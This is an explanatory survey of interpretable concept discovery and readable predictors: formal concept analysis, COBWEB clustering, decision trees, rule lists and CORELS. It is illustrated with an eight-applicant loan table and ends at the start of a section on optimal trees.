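# Discovering human-readable concepts in data, and whether people can check them

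## What a discovered concept is and what it takes to check one

Concept discovery is a branch of machine learning and statistics. The data may be loan files, survey answers, hospital records or chatbot replies. A program searches through possible descriptions of the cases and returns those that pick out a group useful for predicting an outcome or summarising the data. Each result is called a concept, which is a group of cases with a description that a person can read, such as "has missed a payment" or "criticises traditional gender roles".

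Ordinary clustering groups similar cases and leaves a person to work out what they have in common. In 1980 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed conceptual clustering, in which the program also describes each group. Such a program can find only the groups its vocabulary can express, so it may miss a strong grouping in the data. Vocabularies have grown a good deal since then, and language models now write many of the descriptions and often judge them too.

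People want to find and check structure of this kind for reasons that depend on their work. Models help decide who gets credit and who gets bail, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) points out that a regulator asking why one person was denied a loan may need something quite different from a data scientist debugging the model. Scientists use discovery to find things they would not have thought to measure. For example, an economist who collects free-text reactions in an experiment does not know beforehand which ideas the treatment will lead people to mention (Carlson, 2025, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*). Auditors of AI systems are in a similar position. *Position*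 (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a search through human ratings of chatbot answers, of the sort developers use in training. The search found a preference for toxic responses and a dislike of responses that stressed environmental sustainability.

### Eight loan applicants

Take a lender with records of eight past applicants, four of whom repaid.

| Applicant | Steady job (S) | High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Owns home (H) | Outcome |
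|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | | yes | repaid |
| 2 | yes | yes | | | repaid |
| 3 | yes | | | | repaid |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | | defaulted |
| 5 | | yes | yes | | defaulted |
| 6 | | | | yes | repaid |
| 7 | | yes | | | defaulted |
| 8 | | | yes | yes | defaulted |

The four yes/no columns are attributes, meaning recorded properties of a case. A description is a combination of attributes, and its members are the applicants it fits. The members of "has missed a payment" are applicants 4, 5 and 8. "Has high debt and has missed a payment" is narrower and fits only applicants 4 and 5.

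A search is supervised when it has a target outcome, here the last column. All three applicants who missed a payment defaulted, compared with half of all applicants, so a supervised search would rank "missed a payment" near the top. One long-standing version is subgroup discovery, which *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) presents as a tool for exploring data. Subgroup discovery usually scores a group by both its size and how far it differs from the population. The simplest score multiplies the two, giving "missed a payment" 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 and "high debt", where three of four applicants defaulted, 4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 1.

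Without the last column, the search becomes unsupervised. It can no longer look for what predicts default, but it can still find that high debt and missed payments occur together in applicants 4 and 5, or that three of the four applicants with a steady job have never missed a payment. A researcher who wants to know what subjects come up in an open-ended survey is doing an unsupervised search. Many current systems combine the two approaches by building a large set of concepts without reference to an outcome and then selecting the ones that predict something. Peng and colleagues give the example of news headlines, where the question is which concepts go with more clicks. The answer can be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher did not know was attracting readers.

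### Members and description

*Default reasoning over domains and concept hierarchies* traces the idea that a concept has two sides to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century French textbook that treated a concept as a set of objects and a set of attributes that exactly match each other. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory founded by Rudolf Wille, adopted this idea. *Formal Concept Analysis with Many-sorted Attributes* (2018) describes a concept as a "unit of thought" with an extension (its members) and an intension (the attributes they share).

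Different descriptions can pick out the same applicants, even in the loan table. "Has high debt and has missed a payment" picks out applicants 4 and 5, and so does "has missed a payment and does not own a home". Nothing in the eight rows favours one description over the other, but a ninth applicant who rents, owes little and has missed a payment would fit only the second.

In a table like this, the computer determines membership from the columns, so a description cannot be wrong about who its members are. A description written after the group has been found can be. For example, a neural network represents a text as a long list of numbers, and one of those numbers may be high for some texts and low for others for reasons nobody has written down. A person or a language model then looks at a few of the texts where the number is high and describes what they seem to share.

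Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a description based on the top-scoring sentences in one dataset may not fit those in another. BERT is a language model from Google, and the version they used turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They took one of these, neuron 221, and read the sentences for which it was highest. In a set of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a natural description. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events with dates, including an air battle in 1940 and talks about a football stadium. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

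Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators agreed on a shared pattern in 20 of 25 lists of neurons' top sentences, but a given neuron's pattern changed with the dataset, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. They also agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 lists produced from arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers, compared with only 4 of 29 lists of randomly drawn sentences. This seems to be partly because BERT places similar sentences near each other, so almost any way of ranking them puts a few similar ones at the top. The theme a reader finds in those ten sentences may be real but have little to do with the rest.

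Reading only the strongest examples also tests whether a description applies to a group's members but not whether it excludes everyone else, a problem identified in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). Suppose the lender's group is applicants 4, 5 and 8, and someone describes it as "has high debt or has missed a payment". Anyone shown only those three would agree that the description applies to them, but it also applies to applicants 2 and 7, who are not in the group. In the terms Feldhus and Kopf use in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), the description has full coverage because it includes every member, but poor purity because only three of the five people it includes are members. Descriptions by language models tend to be too broad and generic in this way. Feldhus and Kopf add that free-text explanations from such models are more plausible than other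 kinds, meaning more convincing to a reader, but are not guaranteed to be faithful to what the model under study is doing.

A fluent name can make an incoherent concept harder to spot. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of more than 33,000 concepts by having a language model tag documents, grouping the tags and having a language model name each group. They recognised that a group held together by an accident of vocabulary could still receive a confident name, and that a second language model could approve it. So they showed nine people the words most typical of a concept, without its name, and asked whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Across 100 concepts, people said yes in 55% of responses, called the words borderline in 27% and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%. That is a respectable result, but it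 leaves a fair number of names attached to words in which people saw little meaning.

### Four things to check

The word "interpretable" gets used for all of the following, and they need separate tests.

1. Fit: the description applies to the members of the concept and not to other cases.
2. Held-out data: the pattern recurs in cases kept aside during the search.
3. Forward simulation: a person who has the model, or an explanation of it, can work out what it will predict.
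4. Error detection: a person notices when a prediction or an explanation is wrong.

In a test of fit, a judge reads a concept's description and decides which cases belong to it. *Glyph* (2026), a study of discovery in clinical data, counted a concept as interpretable if its description separated cases with the concept from cases without it at least 75% of the time. Of the concepts that came from the text of radiology reports, 88.6% met this threshold, compared with 52.5% of those that came from the scans themselves and were described using the reports. The gap is unsurprising because a radiology report already puts the findings into words. Fit can also weaken in a new setting. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations of the report concepts still held.

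Held-out data guard against accidental matches with the outcome, which a search will find if it tries enough descriptions. In the loan table, an attribute that has no bearing on repayment and holds for three of the eight applicants has a one in fourteen chance of holding only for defaulters. If the search tries a hundred such attributes, about seven will look exactly as good as "has missed a payment".

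Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, did this on purpose with 10.7 million residents of Ontario. They split the residents at random into two halves. In one half, they tested the most common hospital diagnoses until each star sign had two that were significantly more common among its members than among everyone else, which took 223 diagnoses. Scorpios, for instance, were 80% more likely to be admitted with lymphoid leukaemia. In the other half, 22 of the 24 associations failed to reappear. The two that reappeared, bleeding of the gut in Leos and fractures of the upper arm in Sagittarians, are about what one should expect by chance. If no association is real, there is still a 70.8% chance that at least one of 24 tests succeeds. Neither remained significant once Austin and colleagues tightened the threshold to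 allow for the number of tests.

The study is useful here because the description fit its members perfectly and the pattern was still worthless. Anyone can check whether a person is a Scorpio from their birth date.

Testing can also come before naming. In Carlson's method, a program turns each text into about ten thousand unnamed yes/no indicators and tests all of them for a difference between, say, the treated and untreated groups of an experiment, correcting for the number of tests. A language model then describes the indicators that passed, and a sample of texts set aside for the purpose is used to check how good the descriptions are. Carlson wants to keep what economists call a firewall between generating hypotheses and testing them, which researchers easily breach when they read the data before deciding what to measure. But this order also means that a difference can be statistically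 sound while its description is poor. Peng and colleagues have a sensible remedy, which is to label the texts again using only the concept's name and see whether the pattern is still there.

Forward simulation is a person's ability to work out what a model will predict from its inputs. If the lender's whole model is "predict default for anyone who has missed a payment and repayment for everyone else", a clerk can apply it without a computer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested something similar with models of New York apartment prices. Some participants saw a formula with two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), some saw a formula with eight, and others saw only the predictions. The people with the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those with the long one did worse than people who had seen no formula. The two models were almost equally accurate,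 so good predictions and a fully visible formula were not enough to let people work out what a model would predict.

Successful simulation also doesn't prove that a person has grasped the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts, with highlighting meant to show which part of each chart the AI had used. When the highlighting was fully correct, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of 20 right. Asked afterwards what pattern the AI relied on, 12 of the 23 named it, 9 described a different one and 2 reported none. This may be partly because visual patterns are hard to put into words. People's own sense of understanding was also a poor guide. When only 55% of the highlighting was correct, accuracy fell to about 53%, where guessing gives 50%, yet 37% of participants still agreed that they understood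 how the AI worked.

Detecting errors requires still more. The clerk with the missed-payment rule will predict that applicant 7 will repay, but applicant 7 defaulted. Nothing in the rule indicates this error, so to suspect it, the clerk has to consider the applicant's high debt and lack of a steady job.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their test with an unusual apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who could not, and the result was the same with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. In a later experiment, the difference nearly disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest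 that people who are busy with the numbers in a formula can fail to notice that a case is unusual.

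## Building concept hierarchies from listed attributes

Two methods from the 1980s build a hierarchy that a person can read directly. Both start from a table like the lender's, in which someone has already chosen and recorded the attributes. Formal concept analysis finds every group that the attributes can define exactly. Conceptual clustering looks for fewer groups, whose members resemble each other but don't all have to share an attribute.

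### Every concept in the loan table

Wille (2005), in *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, defines a concept with two operations. The first takes a set of attributes B and returns B′, the cases that have all of them. The second takes a set of cases A and returns A′, the attributes that all of them share. The pair (A, B) is a concept when A′ = B and B′ = A, which means that A contains every case with all the attributes in B, and B contains every attribute those cases share. *Formal Concept Analysis* (2025), a paper on differences between software products, describes a table with a cross for each attribute a case has, where a concept is a rectangle of crosses that no rearrangement of rows and columns can make larger.

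The loan table has four attributes, which can form 16 sets. We find the concepts by taking each set, looking up the applicants it fits and checking what else they share. High debt and a missed payment (D and M) fit applicants 4 and 5, who have nothing else in common, so {D, M} belongs to a concept. A steady job and a missed payment (S and M) fit only applicant 4, who also has high debt. {S, M} is therefore not closed, meaning it omits an attribute shared by all the applicants it fits, and we expand it to {S, D, M}. Four more sets, such as {D, H}, fit nobody, and by convention we expand them to the full list of attributes. That leaves 11 concepts.

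| Shared attributes | Applicants |
|---|---|
| none | 1–8 |
| S | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| M | 4, 5, 8 |
| H | 1, 6, 8 |
| S, D | 2, 4 |
| S, H | 1 |
| D, M | 4, 5 |
| M, H | 8 |
| S, D, M | 4 |
| S, D, M, H | nobody |

One concept lies below another when all its members belong to the other. The concept {S, D, M} lies below both {S, D} and {D, M}, so a concept can have more than one parent, unlike in a tree. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a lattice, and Wille draws it as a diagram of circles joined by lines. In one of his examples, the attributes are the reasons 48 young people gave in interviews for why some goods cost more than others. The diagram shows that only the 10- and 11-year-olds gave size and beauty as a reason, while production costs and supply and demand were the dominant reasons among those aged 18 and 19.

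The same table yields rules called implications. The implication B → C holds when every case with the attributes in B also has those in C, or B′ ⊆ C′. In the loan table, two implications are enough to derive all the others:

- Anyone with a steady job and a missed payment has high debt.
- Anyone with high debt and a home has a steady job and a missed payment.

Only applicant 4 supports the first rule. No applicant supports the second, which holds only because nobody in the table has both high debt and a home. Wille calls such a pair of attributes incompatible. The word is accurate in his analysis of triangles, where "acute" and "obtuse" are incompatible and "equilateral" implies "isosceles". Geometry guarantees those rules for every triangle, however few examples the table contains. A lender has no such guarantee, and many people with large debts own homes.

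Software can at least show how little evidence supports a rule. In an example from *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024), a guide to one such program, the output shows that only two planets support the rule that medium-sized planets have moons and are far from the Sun.

### Asking an expert for exceptions

Attribute exploration turns these doubtful rules into questions for an expert. *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021) describes the procedure. The program shows the expert an implication that holds in the table so far and does not follow from those already accepted. The expert either confirms that it holds in general or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. This repeats until no such implications remain.

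A loan officer might answer the first question by recalling someone with a steady job and a missed payment but little debt, and the second by recalling a homeowner with a large mortgage and no other listed attribute. Adding these two people to the table disproves both rules and brings the number of concepts to 13. Three questions remain, each about homeowners who have two of the other attributes. For example, must a homeowner with a steady job and high debt have missed a payment?

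At the end, every implication that is true in the domain follows from the accepted ones, and every false one has a counterexample in the table. This is an unusually good human check, because the question is specific and a single applicant can settle it. However, *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) points out that the guarantee requires an expert who knows the whole domain, including every attribute and every possible case, and calls this impractical. An officer who can't think of an exception may wrongly confirm a rule. Researchers have therefore developed versions that require less of the expert. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) lets the expert answer "unknown", and *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (2022) deals with several experts who each know part of the domain and may disagree.

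Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, replaced the expert with a small language model. Their cases were rare diseases that involve ataxia (loss of coordination), and the attributes were symptoms and signs. One possible rule was that diseases with ataxia, a shrunken cerebellum and tremor always also involve slurred speech. For each rule, the program retrieved short descriptions of diseases, and the model checked up to ten candidate diseases for an exception. The program accepted the rule if the model found none.

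Yang and Lee compared the accepted rules with a curated medical table that the models had not seen. Many rules used symptoms outside that table and could not be scored. Of the rules that could be scored, only 16% to 27% held, depending on the model. Starting with 20 symptoms instead of 10 raised the best figure to 57% but left the worst at 15%. The models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better. But the descriptions were also partly responsible. They often omit symptoms that the curated table lists, so even a stronger model would miss exceptions that depend on those symptoms.

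The procedure leaves a record that a person can inspect. One run logged 55 counterexamples and 132 contradictions between accepted rules and diseases already in the table, but the system didn't correct any of the contradictions. Yang and Lee think an expert should review the output before anyone adopts it, so in their version a person checks the result at the end instead of checking every step.

### Groups that need not share an attribute

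The four applicants who defaulted have no attribute in common, so formal concept analysis cannot treat them as a concept. Conceptual clustering does not always require a shared attribute. In *Learning from Observation*, Michalski and Stepp (1983) developed an early form that still gave each group a logical description and favoured simple descriptions that closely fitted the group's members. In *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering*, Fisher (1987) introduced COBWEB, a program that describes a group by how common each attribute is among its members.

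Fisher tried the program on US senators, giving it their positions on 14 important votes from 1985 but not their parties. It divided them into two groups that roughly matched conservatives and liberals. In the conservative group, the probability of voting for aid to the Nicaraguan Contras was 0.88, and for the MX missile it was 0.90. Eight of the group's ten Democrats formed a smaller group inside it, which differed from the rest mainly in opposing budget cuts. None of these groups was unanimous on any vote.

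COBWEB chooses between groupings with a score called category utility. Suppose someone has to guess all four attributes of an applicant and says "yes" to each as often as it is true. Half of the applicants have a steady job, so the chance of a correct guess is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Three in eight have missed a payment, which gives (3/8)² + (5/8)² = 0.53. Over all four attributes, the expected number of correct guesses is 2.06. Category utility measures how much this number rises when the guesser knows which group the applicant belongs to, divided by the number of groups:

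CU = (1/n) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)²]

Here n is the number of groups, P(Cₖ) is the share of cases in group k, and P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ) is the share of that group for which attribute i has value j. Dividing by n makes the program less likely to put every case in its own group. If the guesser knows whether an applicant has high debt, the expected number of correct guesses rises from 2.06 to 2.88. Dividing that increase by the two groups gives 0.406.

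| Split | Expected correct guesses, out of 4 | Category utility | Outcomes predicted, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (D) | 2.88 | 0.406 | 6 |
| Owns home (H) | 2.87 | 0.402 | 5 |
| Steady job (S) | 2.63 | 0.281 | 6 |
| Missed payment (M) | 2.60 | 0.269 | 7 |

The last column shows how many outcomes the lender would get right by predicting the more common outcome in each group. The missed-payment split predicts default best but has the lowest category utility, because it does little to help predict the other attributes. Knowing whether someone has missed a payment barely helps in guessing whether they own a home, whereas none of the four people with high debt owns one. Even a perfect split into those who repaid and those who defaulted would have a category utility of only 0.281.

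This follows from COBWEB's aim, which is to predict all the attributes well on average. Fisher contrasts this with learning from labelled examples, where the aim is to predict one attribute that a teacher has selected. Adding the outcome as a fifth column helps only a little. High debt still scores highest, at 0.469, and missed payment ties with home ownership at 0.419. A lender who wants to know who will default needs a supervised method, such as a decision tree that chooses its questions by information gain. This measure is closely related to category utility but is calculated only for the outcome.

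When the attributes do vary together, a summary of all of them can predict well. Fisher gave COBWEB 47 records of diseased soybean plants, each with 35 attributes, and it sorted them into the four diseases without seeing the diagnoses. In a second test, he added the diagnosis as another attribute and hid it in the plants he held out. After seeing ten plants, the program diagnosed all the remaining ones correctly. After seeing half of the plants, it guessed attributes correctly 87% of the time on average, compared with 74% for always guessing the most common value. It did worse than that simple guess on four attributes, which had little connection with the others.

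### How COBWEB places a new case

COBWEB takes cases one at a time. Suppose it has divided the eight applicants by debt, and has further divided the four with low debt into the three homeowners and applicant 3. A ninth applicant arrives who has missed a payment and has no steady job, high debt or home. The program first adds the applicant to the counts for the whole table and then compares these options:

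1. Put the applicant in an existing group. The low-debt group gives a category utility of 0.341, and the high-debt group gives 0.330.
2. Start a new group for this applicant alone, which gives 0.309.
3. Merge the two groups that suit the applicant best. Here that would put everyone together and give 0.
4. Replace the best group with its subgroups. With the applicant in the most suitable one, this gives 0.321.

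The applicant joins the low-debt group. COBWEB then repeats the comparison within that group and each smaller one below it until it reaches a single case. This takes little computation because COBWEB examines only one path through the hierarchy. The result may surprise a lender, though, because all three earlier applicants with a missed payment defaulted, while the new applicant, who also missed one, is grouped with four people, three of whom repaid.

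### Where the hierarchies go wrong

The number of formal concepts can double with each attribute. If 20 applicants each have all but one of 20 attributes, and each lacks a different one, then every set of attributes is closed, so the table contains 1,048,576 concepts. That is far more than anyone will read, even though a computer can list them.

Errors add to the clutter because formal concept analysis allows no exceptions. If a clerk wrongly recorded a missed payment for applicant 3, {S, M} would become a twelfth concept, and the rule that those two attributes imply high debt would disappear. The usual remedy is to show only concepts with at least a set number of members. Requiring two members leaves seven of the original 11 concepts and hides the rule that rests on applicant 4. It also hides rare cases, which may be the ones a fraud investigator needs. Another remedy is to accept rules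 that hold for most cases, such as nine in ten.

COBWEB handles stray errors better, since one odd value only shifts a probability. But it makes the best available change for each new case without searching all possible hierarchies, so the result can depend on the order in which the cases arrive. Merging and splitting undo some early mistakes, but COBWEB still needed three passes through the soybean records to find the four diseases.

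Fisher tested how much this matters on four artificial datasets, each with a best grouping and a rival. He ran COBWEB 20 times on each dataset, using random samples of 50 cases. It often missed the best grouping when the two scores were close but rarely when they were far apart. He concluded that COBWEB misses the best grouping only when this loses little predictive ability. This is reasonable for prediction but less reassuring for someone who wants to read the hierarchy. In the loan table, high debt scores 0.406 and home ownership 0.402, so grouping by either would predict attributes almost equally well. But a lender would think of the customers as people with and without large debts after seeing the first grouping, and as homeowners and renters after seeing the second.

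In *Iterative Optimization and Simplification of Hierarchical Clusterings* (1996), Fisher later proposed building a quick first hierarchy and continuing to rearrange it in the background. The lower levels of a hierarchy may reflect accidents of the sample, so Fisher also repeatedly resampled the data to find branches that could be cut. This is a form of the held-out test, and cutting those branches makes the hierarchy shorter to read.

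None of these remedies can supply a missing attribute. The loan table has no column for income, so neither method could discover that people default when their repayments exceed half their income. Someone also had to decide how much debt counts as high, and a different threshold would produce different concepts. Attributes with several values require a similar decision. *CNC-TP* (2026), which builds a classifier from formal concepts, turns each value into its own yes/no column before searching for concepts.

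Recent work avoids the fixed list by applying the old methods to numbers that nobody chose as attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies concept lattices to the numbers inside language models. Researchers have also returned to COBWEB, partly because it can learn one case at a time without losing much of what it learned before. In *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025) describe a version that works directly on image pixels. They trained it on ten batches of handwritten digits, with one digit appearing only in the first two. Neural networks that could not revisit earlier batches lost almost all their ability to recognise that digit, while the COBWEB version declined only gradually.

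*CobwebTM* (Singaravadivelan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to sort documents into topics and subtopics. A language model first turns each document into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Each group stores the average and spread of those numbers, and category utility now measures how much a division reduces the spread. On tweets, programming questions and news articles, the words that characterised CobwebTM's topics occurred together more consistently than those for six other methods' topics. Singaravadivelan and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the documents still affects the result, and that the program can't separate topics that the embeddings don't distinguish.

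The change also removes what made the original hierarchies readable. People can't read an average of 1,024 numbers, so the program picks out typical words after it has formed each group, and those words may describe the group badly. To test whether the topics were interpretable, Singaravadivelan and colleagues added a random word to each topic's list and had a computer measure how similar it was to the others. They did not test whether people could spot the added word. The computed scores differed little between methods, and on the programming questions CobwebTM did worse than most of the other methods.

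## Learning rule lists, decision trees and other readable predictors

Decision trees, rule lists and point scores are supervised models. The programs that learn them choose conditions by how well those conditions predict one outcome, such as loan default. A person can write out the complete model by hand.

### Growing a tree one question at a time

A tree-learning program looks for the yes/no question that best separates the outcomes, divides the cases by the answer and repeats the process within each group. A common measure of separation is information gain, which relies on entropy. In a group where a share p defaulted, the entropy is

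H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A group's entropy is 1 bit when half its members defaulted and 0 when everyone had the same outcome. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two new groups, weighted by group size.

Half of the eight loan applicants defaulted, so the entropy starts at 1 bit. The three who had missed a payment all defaulted, so that group has an entropy of 0. Only one of the other five defaulted, and that group has an entropy of 0.722. The weighted average is (3/8) × 0 + (5/8) × 0.722 = 0.451, so asking about missed payments reduces the entropy by 0.549 bits.

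| Question | Gain among all eight | Gain among the five with no missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment (M) | 0.549 | |
| Steady job (S) | 0.189 | 0.322 |
| High debt (D) | 0.189 | 0.322 |
| Owns home (H) | 0.049 | 0.171 |

The missed-payment split had the lowest category utility of the four, but here it is the best by a wide margin. Among the five applicants who had not missed a payment, S and D tie. The program can split on either one and finish the tree with one more question, about debt if it chose S or about jobs if it chose D. The two trees are worded differently, but both predict default for anyone who has missed a payment or has both high debt and no steady job, so they will make the same prediction for every future applicant.

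Another tie further down the tree matters more. After the questions about missed payments and jobs, only applicants 6 and 7 remain together, and home ownership separates them as well as debt does. A tree that ends with home ownership also classifies all eight applicants correctly, but it makes different predictions about new ones. The loan officer recalled a homeowner with a large mortgage and no other listed attribute. The tree that ends with debt predicts that this person will default, while the tree that ends with home ownership predicts repayment.

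With real data, a program that keeps dividing until every group is pure will fit chance patterns in the sample. The usual remedy is to grow a tree that is too large and then prune it, often by removing branches that don't reduce errors on held-out data.

Computer scientists call this way of building a tree greedy, because the program picks the best question at each step and never reconsiders it. In a finished game of noughts and crosses, for example, player X has won if any of eight lines contains three Xs. A tree can express this rule perfectly, but a greedy program may fail to find it because it judges one square at a time, and each square matters only in combination with others. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, found that two standard greedy programs, CART and C5.0, classified 90% and 94% of held-out boards correctly.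 Their own method, which starts from ready-made combinations of squares, found all eight lines and made no mistakes.

### Growing rules one at a time

A program can also build a model from separate if-then rules. RIPPER, which Cohen introduced in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (1995), learns rules for the rarer outcome and leaves the other as the default prediction. If the rarer outcome is default on a loan, it works like this:

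1. Put two-thirds of the cases at random in a growing set and the rest in a pruning set.
2. Grow a rule by adding one condition at a time, using a version of information gain, until it covers nobody in the growing set who repaid.
3. Prune the rule by dropping conditions from its end. Keep the version with the highest (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of defaulters and repayers it covers in the pruning set.
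4. Remove every case the rule covers and start again with the rest.

Eight applicants are too few to divide into two sets, but we can show the growing step on all of them. The first rule is "has missed a payment", which covers three of the four defaulters. The second can be "has high debt and no steady job", which covers the fourth, applicant 7. Together, the two rules give the same model as the first two trees.

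The pruning score in step 3 replaced an earlier program's score, which oddly ranked a rule covering 2,000 defaulters and 1,000 repayers above a rule covering 1,000 defaulters and one repayer. The new score ranks the second rule higher, at 0.998 compared with 0.33 for the first.

To decide when to stop adding rules, RIPPER counts the bits needed to write down the rules and a list of the cases they get wrong. A rule is useful if it shortens that list by more bits than the rule itself takes to write. RIPPER stops once the total is more than 64 bits above the smallest it has found, then deletes any rules that increase the total. Finally, it goes back over the rules in order, grows a new replacement and a revised version of each, and keeps whichever of the three gives the smallest total.

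This last pass repairs some early mistakes, but the search is still greedy and doesn't show how far the result is from the best possible. RIPPER's great advantage was speed. On an artificial problem with 500,000 cases, it needed about an hour of computing. Cohen projected that C4.5rules, a rival that extracts its rules from a decision tree, would need 79 years.

### Lists that give probabilities

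Letham and colleagues took a less greedy approach with Bayesian rule lists. A standard program first collects every condition or combination of conditions that enough cases meet, such as "diabetes and heart disease". The search then looks for a good selection and order of these. Each possible list has a prior probability, which is higher for lists close to a length the user chooses and for rules with few conditions. Multiplying the prior by a measure of how well the list fits the data gives a score proportional to the list's probability given the data. The search moves, adds or removes one rule at a time at random, and it visits probable lists most often.

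Each rule in the result comes with a probability and a margin of uncertainty. One list, for survival on the Titanic, reads:

- If male and adult, 21%.
- Otherwise, if third class, 44%.
- Otherwise, if first class, 96%.
- Otherwise, 88%.

Each rule applies only to passengers not covered by earlier rules. The first rule has already removed the men, so the 44% is the survival rate of women and children in third class. A reader who looks at that line alone will mistake it for the survival rate of all third-class passengers.

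The same method produced a seven-line list for predicting the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, based on 12,586 patients and more than 4,000 possible factors. The program can also average the predictions of all the lists it has visited. This was slightly more accurate, but a person can't read an average of thousands of lists.

The stroke list starts with the patients at highest risk, but its last two lines give a risk of 4.6% for remaining patients aged 70 or under and 8.7% for everyone else, so a doctor can't assume that the risk keeps falling. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2015) presents a method that ensures the risk never rises from one line to the next. It calculates the risk for each line by multiplying the odds for the line below by a number that is at least 1. In the paper's list for breast tumours, the first rule covers patients aged 60 or over with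 an irregularly shaped tumour, who have an 85% risk of cancer. The risk then falls over five more rules to 10% for the 366 patients whom no rule covers. A doctor looking only for the most urgent cases can stop after the first few lines.

The requirement rules out some accurate lists. With one attribute per rule, a falling list for the lender could be "missed payment, 3 of 3 defaulted; otherwise high debt, 1 of 2; otherwise 0 of 3". This list can't separate applicants 2 and 7. To do that, a rule that steady workers repay would have to come before the rule about debt, and the risk would then rise again. Wang and Rudin report that the requirement sometimes reduces accuracy, though generally not by much.

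### Proving that no better list exists

None of these methods can tell a lender whether a better list was available. CORELS, by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, can. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λK

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise". The user chooses λ, which is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding.

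Suppose each rule for the loan table can use only one attribute. "If M, default; else if S, repaid; else if D, default; else repaid" makes no mistakes and has a total penalty of 3λ. "If M, default; else repaid" misclassifies only applicant 7 and has a total penalty of 0.125 + λ. The longer list has the lower penalty only when λ is below 0.0625. Above that, the best list misclassifies an applicant, because correcting the mistake would take two more rules.

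Four conditions can form 65 lists, counting every order and the list with no rules. A computer could score all 65, but a thousand conditions can form about 10³⁰ lists of up to ten rules. CORELS avoids scoring most of them by using branch and bound, which works here because later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. No completion of a partial list can therefore score lower than the mistakes the partial list has already made plus λ for each of its rules.

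With λ = 0.05, the one-rule list about missed payments has a penalized error of 0.175. Any list that starts with S, D or H misclassifies one applicant with its first rule, so its penalized error is at least 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175, and the search can discard all 48 such lists. Among the lists that start with M, the search finds the three-rule list, whose penalized error is 0.15. The rules M and H make no mistakes when they come first, but they already add 0.10. A third rule would bring the total to 0.15, so extending this list can't improve on the best one found. After examining 10 of the 65 lists, the search has proved that none has a penalized error below 0.15.

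CORELS needs further bounds for larger problems:

- Every rule in the best list must classify at least a share λ of the cases correctly. Otherwise, deleting it would lower the cost.
- Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same cases, so the search can keep whichever makes fewer mistakes. With a thousand conditions and ten rules, this cuts the number of lists by a factor of about 360,000.
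- If two people have identical attributes and different outcomes, any list is wrong about one of them. The search can count such mistakes before it has written the rules that make them.

How much each bound helps depends on the data. Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the records of 6,907 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. It found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove it was the best. Without the bound on identical people, it ran for more than two hours and used up 250 gigabytes of memory without finishing. On records of police searches in New York, the bound on order mattered most. Removing it increased the running time from one minute to more than an hour.

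A typical list for Broward County predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 questions. The proof that a list is optimal applies only to the training cases, the chosen λ and the conditions the program received, which included finer age bands that the researchers had chosen for young people. The researchers also warn that the lists don't show what causes people to reoffend and don't account for the harm done by different kinds of mistake.

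### Optimal trees

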